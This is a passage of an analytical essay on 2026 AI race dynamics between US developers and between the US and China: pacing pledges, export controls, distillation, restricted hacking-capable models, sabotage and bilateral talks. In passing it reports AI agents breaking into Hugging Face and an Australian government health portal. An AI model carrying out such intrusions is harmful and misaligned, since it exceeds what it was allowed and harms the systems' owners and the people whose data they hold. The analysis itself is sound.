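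OpenAI had good commercial reasons to cut off access, whether or not it feared Musk's growing power. Continued access would have made a competitor's product more attractive and might have helped that competitor learn from the models' outputs. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI was responding to Musk's power or to ordinary competition. But the move gives other software firms that rely on one developer a reason to arrange a second supplier, or to hesitate before being acquired by that developer's competitor.

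### Attempts to slow down

Competition has not always stopped leading developers from supporting a slower pace. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

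Altman's reply is what one would expect in a trust dilemma, but it also required little sacrifice. Evaluators with employee-level access could tell outsiders whether a company was keeping its promises, but their presence doesn't slow its research. Both companies also had reason to want a reputation for caution while politicians were considering regulation. The pledges are therefore stronger evidence that the companies would accept monitoring than that they would risk falling behind rivals.

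Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November, when Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

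Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often a few months apart and the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, but an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A company can pause and still be ahead if the pause is shorter than its lead, which is roughly the condition in Anthropic's February policy. The delay is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop for a year, or stop at all if a competitor were about to overtake it.

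The delay also serves Anthropic's own interests. The company used the time to set up restricted computing clusters that make its model weights harder to steal, and it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Better security helps protect an AI system from criminals and foreign spies, but it also prolongs a developer's lead by making the system harder for rivals to copy. A rival who feared Anthropic's power might therefore find the delay only partly reassuring.

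Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that another new rule requires Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The rule addresses the feedback that could turn a small lead into a large one. But if Anthropic produced a new model every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by only about an eighth. The rule's main value may be that it gives people two weeks to examine a model before it is used to improve later ones.

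Amodei proposes a law that would bind competitors, which voluntary pledges can't do, so a cautious company could slow down without being overtaken by another company under the same law. The law would include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could block the training of a model as well as its release.

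Sceptics can attribute the same proposal to self-interest. A large developer can pay for audits and restricted clusters more easily than a small one, so strict rules might protect the leaders from newcomers, as Howard feared licensing would. A call for regulation is therefore poor evidence of a company's motives. A delay the company adopts before any law requires it is better evidence, because competitors can take advantage of it. Competitors that don't want to slow down can keep working until January, and Gangwar asked whether any other company would follow Anthropic.

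## How rival states have behaved

Amodei's proposed law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so its opponents can argue that China would overtake the United States. The strength of that argument depends on what the two governments are trying to do. The race models and the theory of preventive action predict that the United States will try to prolong its lead, and that China will race, copy or turn to sabotage if it expects that lead to become decisive. Otherwise, China has little reason to do anything drastic.

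### What Washington says

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that America leads China and will continue to. Rendall and colleagues quote both as signs that many Americans believe a race has already begun.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) traces how this belief became an argument against safety rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by U.S. states, but it never became law. Supporters warned that without the ban, America would lose an arms race to China. The ban would have traded safety for speed, as the teams in Armstrong's model do, but on behalf of every developer at once.

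Abiri thinks trading safety rules for speed makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers down, and the country ends up more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Some of those who promote them have something to gain. OpenAI, for example, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" in a submission advising the government on AI policy.

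### What Washington sells

The United States has been less consistent in its actions than in its speeches. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, though a government set on winning would hardly sell its rival the means to catch up. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing either.

The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can now get with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept it getting none. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he added that China would make its own if America stopped selling. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that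 he also suggested Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. That would let China keep buying American chips but leave it some way behind.

Until recently Chinese companies could also rent forbidden chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this. It requires licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

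The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of stalling over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Justice Department is investigating over the diversion of chips to China. Trump declined to take sides, saying that one man wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted a "blowup", and either could be right. Most race models represent the United States as a single player with settled aims, and an official in Beijing who saw it that way would have misread this episode.

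It is also unclear how much the earlier controls achieved. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told reporters that a forensic study had found that Chinese developers trained all their advanced models on the most advanced American chips. Other researchers would need to confirm this sweeping claim. If it is right, the controls made Chinese AI more expensive or harder to build but didn't stop it.

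McGuire expects the new rule to do more, and thinks it could "materially widen the lead". If Chinese developers were six months behind and losing the rented chips slowed them to three-quarters of the American pace, they would be nine months behind after one year and twelve after two. The gap might not grow if they learned to do as much with fewer chips.

Export controls are the closest a leading state has come so far to acting early to preserve its advantage. They are far milder than sabotage, since they withhold something from a rival without destroying what it already has. The November rule also has a more ordinary explanation, because it came during a scandal over how American chips had reached China. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

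### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues say it is far from clear that China is in the race that Americans describe. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that China doesn't talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation.

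China's chip orders and its tolerance of open-weight models also fit this view. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind". A state that expected someone to win the race within two or three years would probably buy every good chip it could get. Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, publishes its model weights. A government that wanted a monopoly on superintelligence would have reason to forbid this, though it could still do so later.

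Neither fact is conclusive. Chinese companies may have ordered few H200s because they could rent better chips abroad, in which case orders should rise now that the new rule is in force. Companies that are behind may release open weights simply to win customers.

Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, is evidence on the other side. But Alibaba sells computing power, so it would want large data centres anyway, and the sum is about a quarter of what the Chinese Communist Party spends in one year in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. Abiri cites legal research arguing that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push them towards core technologies such as AI. This suggests that the government wants a strong AI industry, as many governments do.

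The available evidence suggests that China is competing hard in the AI industry but has not committed to an all-out effort to build superintelligence. However, the lack of public statements about such an effort is weak evidence that none exists, because a secret programme would not be announced.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. If American speeches lowered China's estimate of the chance of American restraint from 60% to 40%, below the 50% threshold in the first example of a trust dilemma, China would do better to race, even though its own aims hadn't changed.

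### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead range from about four months to a year. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by four months, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Estimates that compare the two countries' best systems are somewhat longer, at up to nine months, or six to twelve in Amodei's view.

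These figures partly measure different things. A comparison of published models also leaves out unreleased ones. If the best public Chinese model matches an American one released six months earlier, and the American company had already used its model internally for three months, the real gap is nine months, unless the Chinese company also held its model back. Because Anthropic and OpenAI are said to have much stronger unreleased systems, the public figures may well understate the gap.

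Abiri instead uses the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure is from 2025 and is weak evidence of the gap now. A gap in test scores can also shrink because both sides are approaching full marks, so it doesn't show how many months apart they are.

Chinese leaders' beliefs about the gap probably predict China's behaviour better than its exact size does. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard that gambles is both capable and greatly afraid that its opponent will win. China seems capable, but its slow orders of H200s are a reason to doubt that it is that afraid.

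### Copying the leader's work

A state that is a few months behind may do better to copy than to race. The cheapest way to copy is distillation, in which a developer sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing access to the leader's weights. The leader can limit how much each customer asks, close suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning, but these measures also annoy honest customers, and the copier can spread its questions over many accounts.

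Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so it stops working when the leader keeps the model to itself. A rival can still try to steal the weights. When a developer withdraws its best model from sale, it therefore removes a cheap and fairly peaceful way for rivals to keep up and makes espionage more valuable to them. Better security makes espionage harder, but it also leaves rivals with fewer ways to keep up, which gives them more reason to consider sabotage.

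American leaders have long accused other states of theft. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. More recently, US security services suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's then chief executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump said he didn't know whether she was a spy. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think company secrets had been compromised, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even if the suspicion is correct, the case is mostly about chips and provides little evidence about whether China has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

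### Models that other governments cannot freely use

The limits on access to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are the closest test so far of how states react to concentrated control. In September OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities, much as Anthropic restricts its top Mythos model to verified organisations. For the first time, a few American companies, under some direction from their government, have powerful hacking tools that most other governments can't buy.

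This is an imperfect test because keeping a hacking tool from the public also protects foreigners from criminals who would use it, so a government may resent being excluded and still welcome the restriction. Foreign governments have also been harmed by systems that American companies did not mean to release. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A state in that position may care more about being warned quickly than about having the model itself.

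An excluded government can ask for access, but the June order showed that access is worth little if Washington can withdraw it in an afternoon.

A rival state can also build its own systems. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aimed to make the European Union a global leader in AI, and a 2020 survey had already counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. These efforts began before the restrictions on Mythos and Astra, so they can't be a response to those restrictions. The Soviet bomb project also began before the American nuclear monopoly, which seems mainly to have made the project more urgent. Any similar effect in AI would show up in budgets over the next year or two.

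For several middle powers, though, the November chip rule may matter more than access to any one model. A Malaysian or Brazilian company that wants the best chips for a data centre at home now has to wait for an American licence, while an American company in the same country does not. Trump has also said he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad and has announced penalties for those that try. If Washington enforced both policies strictly, these governments would have to rely on computing power inside the United States or turn to Chinese suppliers, which could give China customers and allies despite the American aim of slowing it down.

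Regulation is a weaker response when the regulator depends on the firms it regulates. Abiri reports that Trump pressed allies to loosen their own AI rules. In 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the European Union if EU rules proved too strict. The company stayed, but such a threat puts more pressure on regulators when there are few other suppliers.

### Sabotage

No state appears to have been publicly identified as having sabotaged another country's frontier AI project. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, discuss such attacks only as a possibility. Agents built with OpenAI's models carried out the year's best-known attack on an AI company, the July break-in at Hugging Face.

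The lack of public accusations is weak evidence against the prediction that states will sabotage a leader. A good saboteur would make the damage look like a software fault, and a company that detected an attack might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. If only one attack in five led to a public accusation, there would be a 64% chance that two attacks both remained unknown. The record does make frequent sabotage unlikely, as well as very destructive sabotage, since a data centre fire would be hard to hide.

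The lack of sabotage has several possible causes. China may not believe the American lead will become decisive, or may think it can catch up. It may fear retaliation, or gain more from copying American work than from destroying it. MAIM's supporters could answer that no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack. All these explanations fit the facts so far, so the absence of attacks in 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen if one side's AI began to improve itself very quickly.

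### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to bargain. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out their statements, which agree on nearly everything except the name of the technology. Only the American text calls it "super intelligence". Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

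Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account was more cautious. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

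| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Military use | Humans must take part in any major operation | AI should remain under human control |
| Advanced chips | New restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting | Absent from the official account of that meeting |

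So far, the two sides have agreed on matters that don't affect their relative strength. Neither has promised to train a smaller model, slow its research or open a data centre to inspectors. The United States acted alone on chips, which affect the balance directly. We would expect this from the commitment problem, since states can easily keep a promise that doesn't reduce their power. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American developers should keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

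The military agreement would be hard to enforce. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do. The agreement covers more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons but does no more to reassure a weaker rival, because a president could personally approve a first strike that AI had planned.

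The incident channel looks more useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely use would be to report an AI agent that had broken into websites or other internet resources in either country. Without a warning, the victim might mistake the break-in for an attack by the other state and retaliate. The channel could prevent this kind of false alarm, which is one of those that make preventive action dangerous. A state could also misuse the channel by reporting deliberate sabotage as an accident.

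Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Reports might also reveal how capable a developer's systems are, and he thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect that information. The same trade-off between disclosure and secrecy has led states to reject arms inspections.

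On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. KJZZ reports that he didn't say what the new ones would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. It also reports that he was under pressure from technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Fear of an accident or of voters may therefore explain his change of mind better than a wish to reassure China.

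Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This illustrates the type-shift problem, because one of them will leave office. Trump's power to deliver had already shrunk on 3 November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on hardliners in Washington. If so, China has a reason to settle what it can while he is president, and to keep building its own chips in case his successor abandons the deal. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.
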